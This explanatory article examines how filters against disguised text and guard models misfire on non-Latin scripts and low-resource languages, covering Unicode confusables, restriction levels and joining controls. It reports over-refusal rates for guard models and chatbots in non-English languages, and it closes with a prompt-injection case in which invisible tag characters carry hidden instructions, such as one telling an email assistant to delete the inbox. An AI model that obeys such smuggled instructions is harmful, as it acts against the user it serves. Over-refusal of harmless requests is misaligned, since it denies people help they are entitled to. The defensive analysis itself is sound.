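# How defences against disguised text affect users of non-Latin scripts and low-resource languages

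## Scripts, disguised text and the filters built to catch it

Obfuscation means changing the written form of a text so that an automated filter misses it but a person or language model still understands it. Spammers, harassers and people trying to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot all use it. They swap letters for look-alikes, insert invisible characters, mix alphabets, or switch to a language the filter handles poorly. Social platforms and AI developers respond with rules about characters, statistical tests for strange text, models that judge whether a message is safe, and training that makes a chatbot refuse.

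Much of what these filters look for also occurs in ordinary writing. A Hindi speaker who types in Latin letters, or a Russian speaker who writes the name of an American phone in Latin letters, produces text with the same surface features as disguised text. Developers also have little data for many of these languages, so harmful text in them gets through more easily. Anyone building a filter for multilingual users has to watch for both false alarms and missed harm, which takes some knowledge of how computers store writing.

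### Code points, scripts and tokens

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all text on the web, gives every character a number, its code point. Latin capital A is U+0041. An encoding turns code points into bytes. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) explains that UTF-8, the most common encoding, uses one to four bytes per code point. A font supplies the glyph, the shape on the screen. Latin a and Cyrillic а look the same in most fonts but have different code points, so a program that compares code points will treat them as unrelated letters. Such pairs are called homoglyphs, or confusables.

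A script is a collection of letters and signs used to write one or more languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) gives the example of Cyrillic, of which Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian each use a different subset. Each Unicode code point has one script value. Commas and European digits, which many scripts share, have the value "Common".

Many scripts of South and Southeast Asia write vowels as signs attached to consonants, which Unicode classifies as combining marks rather than letters. The Nepali word for the Nepali language, नेपाली (nepālī), contains three letters and three marks.

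| Level | Nepali | नेपाली |
|---|---|---|
| Syllables | ne, pa, li | ने, पा, ली |
| Code points | 6 letters | 3 letters (n, p, l) and 3 vowel signs (e, ā, ī) |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 6 | 18 |
| Pieces, if a word is a run of letters | 1 | 6 |
| Pieces, if a word is a run of letters and marks | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows concern tokens, the chunks of text that a language model takes as input. Many tokenisers first cut text into pieces by a fixed rule, then merge frequent neighbours only within each piece. A widespread rule, inherited from OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. It doesn't count vowel signs as letters, so it cuts at each one, and nepālī takes at least six tokens.

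Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, trained two tokenisers that differed only in this rule. Nepali text took 4.78 tokens per word under the letters-only rule and 1.58 under the rule that accepts marks. Raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95% changed the letters-only figure by only 1.7%. They found the letters-only rule in 63.3% of the most-downloaded text-generation models that they could classify on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The rule does not harm ordinary Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese text. So even when nothing is disguised, a filter that counts tokens or scores their probability works with text that has been split differently in Nepali than in English.

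### Ordinary writing mixes scripts

Standard Japanese writing uses four scripts, including Latin letters. The usual word for a T-shirt, Tシャツ, is a Latin letter followed by three katakana characters. Russian uses the Cyrillic alphabet, but foreign names often stay in their original script, as in "купил iPhone" ("bought an iPhone"). In *Stanceosaurus 2.0* (2024), a collection of tweets about misinformation, about 12% of the Russian tweets contain Latin letters, and acronyms such as NATO appear in both alphabets.

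Kazakh is a harder case, because Kazakhstan is moving from Cyrillic to Latin and many people also mix Kazakh with Russian. Among the customer reviews in *KazSAnDRA* (2024), 2,617 are more than three-quarters Latin, and another 1,360 are between a quarter and three-quarters Latin. Some reviewers write entirely in Cyrillic but replace the specifically Kazakh letters with Russian ones, which is the kind of letter substitution that character filters are built to catch.

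How often English words appear in Arabic text depends on the subject. *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities* (2026) found at least one meaningful English word in Latin letters in 3.2% of tweets about bipolar disorder but 28.5% of those about ADHD, mostly because people write the acronym in English. A single word can also mix scripts. Transcripts in *ZAEBUC-Spoken* (2024), a corpus of Arabic and English speech, attach the Arabic article al- to the English phrase "social media", a combination that a rule against two scripts in one word would reject.

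Romanisation is writing a language in Latin letters when it normally uses another script. The Hindi for "how are you?" is आप कैसे हैं, but many people type it as "aap kaise hain", an example from *The Invisible Gap* (2026). The words and grammar are still wholly Hindi. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation and found that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. Romanisation was less common in Marathi, at 165 of 418 messages in their sample. One Hindi message, "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asks what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. It drops vowels freely and spells the Hindi for "what" in two ways. Apart from the English word "month", none of its words would match a Devanagari or English dictionary.

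### Four disguises and the layers that answer them

Disguises come in four kinds, and each has an innocent double.

- **Look-alike letters.** The writer replaces a letter with a homoglyph from another script. The Kazakh reviewers who type Russian letters do something close to this for convenience.
- **Invisible characters.** The writer inserts code points that have no glyph, which breaks up a word that a filter would otherwise match. Some languages need two of these characters, the joining controls, for correct spelling. Many emoji need one as well: the face with spiral eyes is two emoji with an invisible joiner between them, as Di Cristofaro shows.
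- **Mixed scripts.** The writer combines several scripts in one word or message, as Japanese and Kazakh writers do every day.
- **A change of language.** The writer translates a harmful request into a language that the safeguards cover badly, romanises it, or uses two languages in one message (code-switching). Here the double is anyone who simply speaks that language.

Character rules are the usual defence against look-alike letters, invisible characters and cruder forms of script mixing. They reject, delete or replace characters based on code points alone, without interpreting the message, so they are predictable and take little compute. The best-known rules come from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), which covers identifiers such as web addresses, where one string must not be mistaken for another. The standard states that excluding a character from identifiers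 does not affect its use in general text. Developers who apply the same rules to chat messages are using them outside that purpose.

Statistical filters catch garbled or mixed text that lists of characters miss. They score a whole string, for instance by its perplexity (how improbable it is under a language model), and block strings that score too high. A message can therefore be blocked because text like it is rare in the data the score is based on, regardless of its content.

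A change of language may leave no unusual characters to detect, so the defence has to work on meaning. One such defence is a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a prompt, a reply or an agent's action is safe. Another is the chatbot's own training to refuse harmful requests. Both depend on safety data in the language of the request, and chatbots often support more languages than their safety training covers. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. A later review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), cites work finding that safeguards weaken sharply on low-resource and mixed-language input.

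### False positives and misses

A filter can flag something harmless, which is a false positive, or let something harmful through, which is a miss. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items let through. When a chatbot or its guard declines a harmless request, the false positive is called over-refusal.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, supply a worked case. They ran PolyGuard, an open guard model trained on seventeen languages including Arabic, on Arabic test sentences that native speakers had written or validated. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

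| Arabic test sentences | Flagged | Let through | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 609 | 273 | 882 | 69.0% false positives |
| Hateful, without slurs or insults | 122 | 23 | 145 | 15.9% misses |

The harmless sentences were deliberately hard and included people quoting hate to condemn it, so PolyGuard would surely flag less than 69% of harmless everyday Arabic. Its developers also built it to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. The study's three authors all have ties to a company that sells the kind of detection software their argument favours, although they tested none of its products. The comparison with English is stronger evidence. PolyGuard did worse on both counts in Arabic than on the same kind of test in English, where it flagged 60.7% of harmless sentences and missed 0.7% of hateful ones.

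A filter can make more of both errors in one language than in another if it scores messages in that language less accurately. A filter typically gives each message a score and flags those above a cut-off. If the scores stay the same, raising the cut-off reduces false positives but increases misses. When a system scores English well, most harmful messages score higher than harmless ones, and some cut-off keeps both errors low. In a language it scores badly, the two groups' scores overlap, and no cut-off keeps both errors low. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the overlap to judging harm by vocabulary and surface form, which gives a high score to harmless speech containing a marked word and a low score to a threat in polite words. Native speakers sorted the Arabic sentences far better than the model did, so the sentences were not obscure in themselves.

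Refusals show a related pattern. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with versions that lacked the refusal mechanism, in English and five other languages. They measured how much safety training reduced unsafe answers to harmful prompts. For harmless prompts that merely sound sensitive, they measured how often a judging model rated the answer from the version without safeguards as better. Most of the non-English results showed less protection than English and a greater loss of usefulness, which they call a double penalty. Qwen3's safeguards often failed to engage in some languages, which is the only reason it seemed to lose little usefulness there. The prompts were machine translations, so they may not resemble what native speakers would type.

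When repairs do not improve the scores, they tend to trade one kind of error for another. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports six rounds of added training data and one change of training objective for a small guard model meant to withstand obfuscation. Repeatedly, the model either caught more disguised harmful requests and blocked more disguised harmless ones, or did less of both.

Low rates can mislead too, because harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones on most services. *SITO* (2026), a test of one commercial text-safety service, measured false-positive rates of 1.3% on English and 4.3% on original Ukrainian text. Suppose a service handles 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. At those rates it would wrongly flag about 129 messages in English and 426 in Ukrainian, and in the Ukrainian case most of its flags would be mistakes even if it caught every harmful message. (The true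 gap may well be smaller. The statistical intervals overlap, and every Ukrainian false positive was a test item written to differ from a harmful one by a minimal edit.)

Both rates also depend on correct labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) rechecked its guard model's errors on an English benchmark. The smaller version's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, because most of the apparent misses were harmless items mislabelled as harmful. Almost all of its false positives were real errors.

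### Low-resource is not the same as non-Latin

Researchers commonly rank languages using a scheme from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The scheme sorts languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text they have, measured by Wikipedia pages, and how many labelled datasets they have, measured by entries in two large catalogues.

| Class | Data | Languages | Examples |
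|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | 2,191 | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost nothing labelled | 222 | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | Swahili, Amharic, Zulu |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew |
| 4 | Much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | Russian, Korean, Vietnamese |
| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | English, Japanese, Spanish |

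Joshi and colleagues treat classes 0 to 2 as having limited data or none. The classes are a rough guide, and the counts date from 2020. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which uses the same scheme, gives Slovene, an official language of the European Union, as an example of class 0. A language's general resources also don't reliably indicate its safety resources. Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 publications and found about ten times as much safety research on English as on Chinese, the next most studied language. None of the eleven languages in the PolyGuard test, including Arabic, counts as low-resource.

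A language's script creates a separate risk from its lack of resources. Swahili is low-resource but uses Latin letters, so character rules will rarely affect it, though a guard model may have learned little about it. Japanese is high-resource but mixes four scripts, so character rules may flag it. Amharic, which is in class 2 and uses the Ethiopic script, faces both risks. Script also affects token counts among African languages. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that those in Latin letters mostly take between 1.2 and 4.0 tokens per word, while Amharic and Tigrinya take 6 to 10 on most tokenisers. N'Ko, which has its own script, takes 8.7 to 10.9.

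Romanisation rewrites a text in Latin letters without changing its language. According to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), romanised South Asian text needs 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens as the same text in native script on cl100k, a tokeniser from OpenAI's GPT-4 period. On the tokeniser of Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages, romanised text in nine of those languages needs 1.55 to 1.86 times as many tokens as native script. A filter tuned on one of these tokenisers can therefore behave quite differently on the same sentence when used with the other.

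## Checking for look-alike letters and mixed scripts

The Unicode Consortium updated Unicode Technical Standard 39, its rules for identifiers, to version 18.0.0 in August 2026. The standard includes a test for whether two strings look alike and a test for which scripts a string mixes.

### Comparing strings by their skeletons

To test whether two strings look alike, a program reduces each to a skeleton and checks whether the skeletons are equal. For text that runs from left to right, there are four steps:

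1. Rewrite the string in decomposed form, in which é becomes e plus a separate accent.
2. Delete characters that normally have no visible form, including the joining controls.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype from a data file, confusables.txt. Cyrillic с becomes Latin c, and œ becomes o and e. A character that the file does not list stays as it is.
4. Decompose the result again.

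The string "pаypаl" has a Cyrillic а in place of each Latin a in "paypal". Step 3 turns each Cyrillic а into a Latin a, so both strings have the skeleton "paypal" and are confusable. If a string contains Hebrew or Arabic, the program first puts its characters in the order they would appear on screen, because strings stored in different orders can look identical.

The comparison matches some strings that no reader would confuse. If X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, it treats X and Z as alike too. Turkish ı and i share a prototype because they look the same with an accent above them, although Turkish treats them as different letters. The Consortium accepts these matches because a finer measure of similarity would need much more computation and better data.

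The data file also has gaps. It does not cover cases like the Tamil word shri, which has two spellings that look identical on some very common platforms. A developer who writes as paultendo found that version 17 lacked the Georgian letter ი, which moderately resembles a Latin o in a few fonts.

### Working out which scripts a string belongs to

The test for mixed scripts first lists the scripts that use each character, then adds any writing system that combines one of those scripts with others. For example, hiragana and katakana also count as Japanese, and hangul as Korean. Han (Chinese) characters count as both Japanese and Korean, and as part of two Chinese systems, one of which combines Han with Latin. Latin letters also count as part of that system. Commas and European digits count as part of every script.

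A string's resolved script set contains the scripts and writing systems that all its characters have in common. If the set is empty, the string is mixed-script. Otherwise it is single-script, even if the set has several members. The genuine "paypal" is single-script because all its letters share Latin. The disguised version is mixed-script because its Cyrillic letters share no script with its Latin ones.

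The standard combines the two tests to sort confusable pairs into three classes:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-script | Same skeleton, and at least one script in common | Croatian "ljeto" (summer), with lj typed as two characters or as the single character ǉ |
| Mixed-script | Same skeleton, no script in common | "paypal" and "pаypаl" |
| Whole-script | A mixed-script pair in which each string is single-script | Latin "scope" and Cyrillic "ѕсоре" |

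Every letter in "ѕсоре" is Cyrillic, so a filter that looks only for mixed scripts will pass it. It will also pass words written in the mathematical letters that people use as decorative fonts, because Unicode gives those letters the script value Common, which is compatible with every script.

### The six restriction levels

An identifier's restriction level indicates how freely it mixes scripts. Each level also admits everything that the stricter levels admit.

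| Level | Name | What it admits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASCII-Only | Unaccented Latin letters, European digits and basic punctuation |
| 2 | Single Script | Any single-script string |
| 3 | Highly Restrictive | Latin with Japanese, with Korean, or with Han and Bopomofo (a phonetic script for Chinese) |
| 4 | Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other Recommended script, except Cyrillic or Greek |
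| 5 | Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts, such as "Toys-Я-Us" |
| 6 | Unrestricted | Anything, including characters outside the identifier profile |

The identifier profile is a list of permitted characters, and a string that contains any other character goes straight to level 6. The default profile does not include the space, so any message with a space is graded level 6, whatever its language. A developer who wants to grade messages has to skip that step. The following grades ignore spaces, and each phrase means "bought an iPhone".

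| Language | Phrase | Scripts besides Latin | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 买了iPhone | Han | 2 |
| Japanese | iPhoneを買った | Han, hiragana | 3 |
| Hindi | iPhone खरीदा | Devanagari | 4 |
| Russian | купил iPhone | Cyrillic | 5 |
| Greek | αγόρασα iPhone | Greek | 5 |

The Chinese phrase counts as single-script because the standard recognises Han with Latin as one writing system. For the others, the procedure drops the Latin letters and examines what remains. Han and hiragana are both part of Japanese, so that phrase is level 3. Devanagari is a Recommended script, so that phrase is level 4. The rules for level 4 exclude Cyrillic and Greek, which share many letter shapes with Latin, so the last two phrases are level 5.

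A filter that accepts messages up to level 4 would therefore block Russian or Greek messages that name an American phone, but not Hindi, Japanese or Chinese ones. It could reject up to about 12% of the Russian tweets in *Stanceosaurus 2.0*, the share that contain Latin letters. A cut-off at level 3 would also reject Hindi and Arabic messages that contain an English word, including more than a quarter of the Arabic tweets about ADHD described earlier. Romanised Hindi uses only basic Latin letters, so these rules almost never affect it, whether it is harmful or not.

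Grading each word separately avoids most of this damage, because "купил" and "iPhone" each use only one script. "pаypаl" still fails. But some ordinary words mix scripts. Russian "IT-компания" (IT company) is at level 5, and an English word with the Arabic article attached is at level 4.

Developers can add spaces and punctuation to the list and keep the rest of the profile working. Dropping the profile altogether also lets in the mathematical letters that the default profile excludes, because they pass at level 2.

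### What the tests do to ordinary messages

The skeleton test compares two strings. A developer with only one string can instead check whether it has a look-alike in another script. The Unicode Consortium warns that both the whole-script and mixed-script versions of this check are likely to flag many legitimate strings. For example, the English words "scope" and "circle" both have Cyrillic look-alikes.

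The Consortium suggests judging a domain name's script by its context, such as its ending. Latin "circle" is normal before .com, and its Cyrillic look-alike is normal before the Russian ending .рф, but a browser might warn users if the endings were swapped. A chat message has no such ending to check.

Using skeletons to clean up text does more damage. The idea is tempting, since replacing each message with its skeleton would undo many disguises before a word filter or classifier reads it. The Consortium says the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers", partly because the result is a jumble of scripts. Ordinary words show what goes wrong:

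- **Russian "сор" (litter)** becomes the English word "cop", because the file maps all three letters to Latin ones.
- **Russian "рис" (rice)** becomes a Latin p and c around a Cyrillic и. The writer used one script, but a later check for mixed scripts would flag the word.
- **Turkish "sık" (often)** becomes "sik", a vulgar word for penis.
- **The number 11** becomes two letters l, in every language that uses European digits.

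This cleaning also makes filters miss words they should catch. A list of Russian slurs will no longer match Russian text after some of its letters have been converted to Latin ones, unless the developer converts the list the same way.

The mappings also don't reliably recover what the writer meant. paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the file maps the old-fashioned long s (ſ) to f, which it resembles, while NFKC, one of Unicode's standard forms of normalisation, maps it to s.

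A filter can avoid these errors if it uses skeletons only for matching and passes on the original text unchanged. It could, for instance, compare a word's skeleton with those of banned words only if the word mixes scripts. That rule would leave "сор" and "sık" alone, but it would miss an English word disguised entirely in Cyrillic letters, so the developer has to decide which error matters more.

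A match is also weak evidence of bad intent. Di Cristofaro notes that look-alike characters are widespread on social media, where people and brands choose typefaces as part of how they present themselves. The standard's rules for email make a similar allowance by letting the display name mix scripts and include emoji, although they limit script mixing in the address itself.

The standard has a separate test for strings that combine two sets of digits, because a digit in one set can look like a different digit in another. The Bengali four (৪), for example, looks like a European 8. Such a combination is suspicious in a domain name, but an ordinary Bengali message might well give a price in Bengali digits and a phone number in European ones.

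### Scripts that the default profile leaves out

The default profile also excludes most of the world's scripts entirely. In Unicode Standard Annex 31, the Unicode Consortium sorts scripts into three groups:

- **Recommended:** 28 scripts in widespread modern use, including Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Greek, Ethiopic and Tibetan.
- **Limited Use:** 35 modern scripts with narrower use. They include Cherokee, N'Ko and Adlam (both used in West Africa), Tifinagh (used for Amazigh languages in North Africa), Javanese, Hanifi Rohingya and Canadian Aboriginal Syllabics.
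- **Excluded:** mostly historic or liturgical scripts, but also some living ones, such as the traditional Mongolian script.

The default profile includes only the Recommended group. These lists date from Unicode 17, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026) reports only that that version's new scripts joined the Excluded group.

A word in a Limited Use script therefore goes to level 6 even if it mixes no scripts. The Cherokee name for the Cherokee language, ᏣᎳᎩ, gets a worse grade than "Toys-Я-Us", which mixes scripts deliberately. A filter that accepts everything up to level 5 would let "Toys-Я-Us" through and reject ᏣᎳᎩ. It would also reject every message in N'Ko or Tifinagh, a false-positive rate of 100% for people who write in those scripts. Amharic is unaffected because the Ethiopic script is Recommended.

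Developers may add scripts to the profile if they document the change, and the Consortium names the Limited Use scripts as common candidates. It cautions that checking these scripts for look-alikes has not been a priority. Adding N'Ko would stop the automatic rejection of N'Ko text, but the skeleton test may miss some disguises that use N'Ko letters.

A software update can change the profile too. Unicode 17 moved Bopomofo to Limited Use, on the grounds that people use it mainly for teaching. The rule for level 3 still includes Bopomofo, but the default profile now rejects it before that rule applies. The Consortium does not guarantee that a permitted character will stay permitted, but it lets developers keep the older status for characters that become restricted. Anyone who relies on the default profile should rerun their multilingual tests after each Unicode update.

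### How browsers apply the rules

Browsers apply these rules at scale to the kind of text they were written for, including internationalised domain names, which contain characters beyond basic Latin. When such a name fails a browser's checks, the browser usually displays its punycode, an encoding in basic Latin characters. The Austrian address öbb.at, for example, becomes xn--bb-eka.at. The site still works, but the reader can no longer read its name.

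Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* sets out the current rules for Chrome. The browser checks each part of a domain name separately and shows punycode if the part fails any of a series of tests, including these:

- It contains a character outside the standard's permitted set.
- It mixes scripts beyond level 3. Chrome is slightly stricter than the standard here, because only unaccented Latin letters may appear beside Chinese, Japanese or Korean.
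- It mixes two sets of digits.
- It has a mixed-script look-alike.
- It consists entirely of, say, Cyrillic letters that look Latin, and the ending after the last dot is not one where Cyrillic names are common.
- Its skeleton, after removal of accents, matches that of a popular site.

Under these rules, "сор" would appear as punycode before .com but as written before .рф or .ru. Chrome also shows a full-page warning for some look-alikes of popular or recently visited sites. This can affect honest owners who have registered both the plain and the accented spelling of their own name, but they can avoid the warning by redirecting one address to the other.

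Chrome's developers have adjusted the balance between false alarms and misses more than once. In *Implement a new IDN display policy*, the Google engineer jungshik at first turned off the check for whole-script look-alikes. That check would have blocked "рф" itself, the German word "bücher" (books) and the Swedish name "färgbolaget". Chrome later added a narrower check for Cyrillic.

In October 2017 the same engineer tightened the limit on mixing scripts from level 4 to level 3. Shin (2017) explained in *Change the script mixing policy to highly restrictive* that the .com, .net and .org registries already refused names that combined Latin with a non-Latin script other than Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The change would therefore have little effect on legitimate names, but it would protect users from mixed-script names under domain endings with looser rules. A message filter that made the same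 change would start to block Hindi and Arabic messages that contain a brand name in Latin letters.

Firefox developers argued over the Cyrillic check in 2017, in response to a bug report by wvsrk1lx, *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*. The reporter had registered a Cyrillic look-alike of a well-known address to show that users could not tell the two apart. Gervase Markham, who was responsible for Mozilla's policy on such names, opposed copying Chrome. He argued that restricting Cyrillic words because they resemble Latin ones would make Cyrillic a second-class script, and that users of Latin script would object if the roles were reversed. He had also never seen anyone lose anything of value to this kind of spoof, and he thought registries should prevent it.

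Others in the discussion replied that registries had failed to do so, and that a browser must let people see which site they are visiting. Some proposed showing Cyrillic only to users whose settings included a language written in it. Markham objected that many people use software in a language other than their own, and that Russian readers can't tell identical letters apart either.

Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* acknowledges that its system permits names such as the all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре.tld", which looks like the Latin "scope.tld". Firefox's rules may have changed since then. Punycoder, a site about domain encoding, says they now include checks that depend on the domain's ending.

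### Registries and programming languages

A domain registry knows which names already exist, so it can be more selective than a browser. As the Unicode Consortium describes, a registry can declare two characters to be variants of each other. Names may use either character, but the first name registered blocks any later name that differs from it only by such variants. ICANN, the domain-name authority, writes separate rules for each script. Its *Root Zone Label Generation Rules for the Cyrillic Script* (2025) is a draft for the top level of the domain-name system.

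Under variant rules of this kind, somebody could register the Cyrillic "сор" unless the Latin "cop" was already taken. The rule applies in both directions, but Latin names were available long before internationalised names were introduced in 2003.

Designers of programming languages face the same choice, because a variable name containing a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one can mislead code reviewers. Urban (2022), in *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39*, proposed making C++ enforce a variant of level 4 and reject Limited Use scripts. Programmers could then name variables in their own language only if its script was a common one.

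The same year, Leroy's *Mixed-script detection in identifier chunks* (2022) proposed a test that would accept script mixtures with a legitimate linguistic reason. Leroy noted that comparing the names actually in use addresses spoofing more fully than looking for mixtures does. A message filter can apply that principle only to a fixed list of protected or banned terms, because there is no register of permitted sentences.

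### Missing measurements

There appear to be no published false-positive rates for these tests on ordinary multilingual messages. The nearest figures are counts of existing domain names that Chrome would have shown as punycode under the policy introduced with Chrome 51, which jungshik reported:

| Ending | Internationalised names, approx. | Shown as punycode |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
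| .рф | 860,000 | None |
| .xyz | 200,000 | 48 (0.02%) |
| .jp | 25,000 | 3 (0.01%) |

Of the .com names affected, 94% failed because they used characters that weren't permitted, not because they mixed scripts or resembled another name. According to the Firefox discussion, the later check for Cyrillic look-alikes affected about 2,800 more .com names, or 0.28%. Nobody in that discussion knew how many of these were real businesses rather than demonstrations of the spoof.

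These low rates would not carry over to a message filter. They include all flagged names, harmless or not, and registries had already refused many mixed-script names before Chrome checked them. Domain names also contain no spaces and seldom hold a whole phrase. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) FAQ*, most internationalised names are in Chinese, Latin or Cyrillic characters. The totals are therefore weak evidence about Hindi or Amharic, let alone N'Ko.

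The argument against applying the rules unchanged to messages therefore depends on how the rules are defined and how often people mix scripts. For some groups, the definitions alone are enough to make every message fail, as happens with Cherokee under the default profile. For Russian or Hindi, the share of harmless messages that fail depends on the cut-off, whether the filter grades words or whole messages, and what people write about. A developer can measure this share by testing the filter on a sample of harmless messages in each language before deploying it.

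## Removing invisible characters and normalising text

Before checking a message, many filters delete invisible characters, and some also convert the remaining text to a standard form or strip its accents. Deleting invisible characters rejoins words that a writer has split with them to get past a list of blocked words. It also removes instructions written entirely in these characters, which a language model can read.

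When invisible characters are used to split words, a filter can remove them from a copy used for matching and leave the original unchanged, as with skeletons. A hidden instruction, however, has to be removed from the text the model receives, so deleting too much changes what the user wrote.

### Joining controls

The zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) keeps two neighbouring letters from joining, and the zero-width joiner (ZWJ) requests a joined shape. The Unicode Consortium gives three examples of words that need them:

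| Language | Correct spelling | Control | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | نامه‌ای, "a letter" (the kind you post) | ZWNJ | نامهای, "names of" |
| Malayalam | ദൃക്‌സാക്ഷി, "eyewitness" | ZWNJ | ദൃക്സാക്ഷി, an incorrect form |
| Sinhala | ශ්‍රී ලංකා, "Sri Lanka" | ZWJ | ශ්රී ලංකා, with an unacceptable form of "Sri" |

Deleting the ZWNJ can also change a Persian word's meaning. The Unicode Consortium's guidance on source code gives the example of به‌روز ("update"), which becomes the name بهروز (Behrooz).

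Standard Persian spelling puts a ZWNJ after the prefix mi-, which most present-tense verbs take, as in می‌خواهم ("I want"). A filter that flags every message with a ZWNJ would flag a lot of carefully typed Persian. Deleting the character does less harm in these verbs, because many people already leave it out of casual messages.

The Consortium defines three contexts in which an identifier may contain a joining control:

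- **A1** allows a ZWNJ between two letters that would otherwise join, as in the Persian example.
- **A2** allows a ZWNJ between two consonants if a virama comes before it. A virama is a sign that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel. The Malayalam word meets this condition.
- **B** allows a ZWJ after a consonant and a virama, unless a vowel sign follows directly. "Sri Lanka" meets this condition.

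The rules do not allow two joining controls in a row in any context, so they also block long runs of joiners that encode hidden text. The rules are less effective in Tamil, which needs a joining control in only one sequence. They accept other Tamil sequences too, and most of these look the same with or without the control.

The contexts also exclude some ordinary text. The Bengali spelling of "RAM" (computer memory), র‍্যাম, has its ZWJ before the virama, which context B does not allow. The Consortium says that more advanced software can permit this sequence. Emoji joined by a ZWJ fit none of the three contexts, so a message filter also needs a list of valid emoji sequences.

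A control outside these contexts is not a good reason to block a message. Persian keyboards can have a key for the ZWNJ, and people sometimes press it where it has no effect. A filter can delete the stray control without changing how the word looks.

### Why Unicode 15.0 restricted the joining controls

Until version 15.0, Unicode's security profile for identifiers allowed both the zero-width joiner (ZWJ) and the zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ). *Proposal for an option in UAX #31 to prohibit ZWJ/ZWNJ* (Freytag and Suignard, 2022) argued that the few words that need them for correct spelling did not justify the risk of allowing characters that people may be unable to detect. It said that an identifier only has to be a "useful mnemonic" and need not represent every word of a language faithfully. The top level of the domain-name system already banned both characters.

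In *Status report of the source code working group for UTC #171*, Leroy and Davis (2022) recommended a change for version 15.0 in response to this proposal. Since then, developers who follow the security profile and want to allow joining controls have had to declare a modified profile and apply the three contexts. A Chromium patch distributed by openSUSE updates the browser's domain-name check to match the new status.

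The Consortium later allowed the controls again under a different set of rules, the default syntax for identifiers in programming languages. Leroy and Davis (2022), in *Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling*, argued that the controls had "important linguistic use" and that the syntax had excluded them only because of their technical category. The syntax already allowed all 256 variation selectors, most of which have no visible effect in almost any context.

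Leroy (2023), in *Recommendations of the source code working group for UTC #174*, added that comparing skeletons already deals with the security risk because skeletons omit the controls. He kept the context checks because they catch typing mistakes.

According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Identifiers and Syntax* (2025), the default syntax includes joining controls, but developers should normally remove them from general-purpose identifiers because software may not display their effect. That advice, like the other identifier rules, doesn't apply to chat messages, which have to convey whatever words the writer chose.

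### Direction controls

Arabic and Hebrew letters run right to left, but Latin words and numbers beside them run left to right. Software works out the display order from the characters, and direction controls correct it when the result is wrong.

The Unicode Consortium gives the example of an Arabic sentence meaning "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google", with both company names in Latin letters. Two invisible control characters make it display correctly in a left-to-right setting. Without them, the names swap places and the sentence appears to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

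Numbers can also appear in the wrong place. W3C's *How to use Unicode controls for bidi text* gives an example in which a browser treats a number as part of the right-to-left phrase before it. Web developers can usually prevent this with markup, but many chat messages are plain text, which the W3C notes may need the controls.

Deleting direction controls changes what people see but not the order in which a computer stores the other characters, so a language model would still receive "YouTube" first. A filter can therefore remove the controls from the model's copy with little harm, as long as recipients and human moderators see the original.

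The abuse relies on the same difference between stored and displayed order, which can make readers see one text while a filter checks another. The Unicode Consortium permits three simple direction marks in the display name of an email address. It forbids controls that stay in effect until another character ends them, because they could reorder text outside the name.

That rule would still break the sentence about YouTube, which uses forbidden controls. A gentler rule for messages would close any control the writer left open. It would delete controls only if they fall inside a word or are overrides, which force letters to run against their normal direction and are rarely needed in ordinary writing. A writer could still use the remaining controls to rearrange whole words.

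### Tag characters

Unicode designed tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) to label the language of a text invisibly. According to Cisco, their only legitimate use now is in certain flag emoji. The flag of England, for example, is encoded as a black flag followed by five tag letters spelling "gbeng" and a tag that marks the end.

Tags can spell out other text just as easily. Cisco reports that the security researcher Riley Goodside showed in January 2024, using ChatGPT, that tags could carry hidden instructions. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* suggests that models can read tags because tags appeared in their training data. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a possible attack by email, in which a user asks an assistant for a summary and the assistant also obeys a hidden instruction to delete the inbox.

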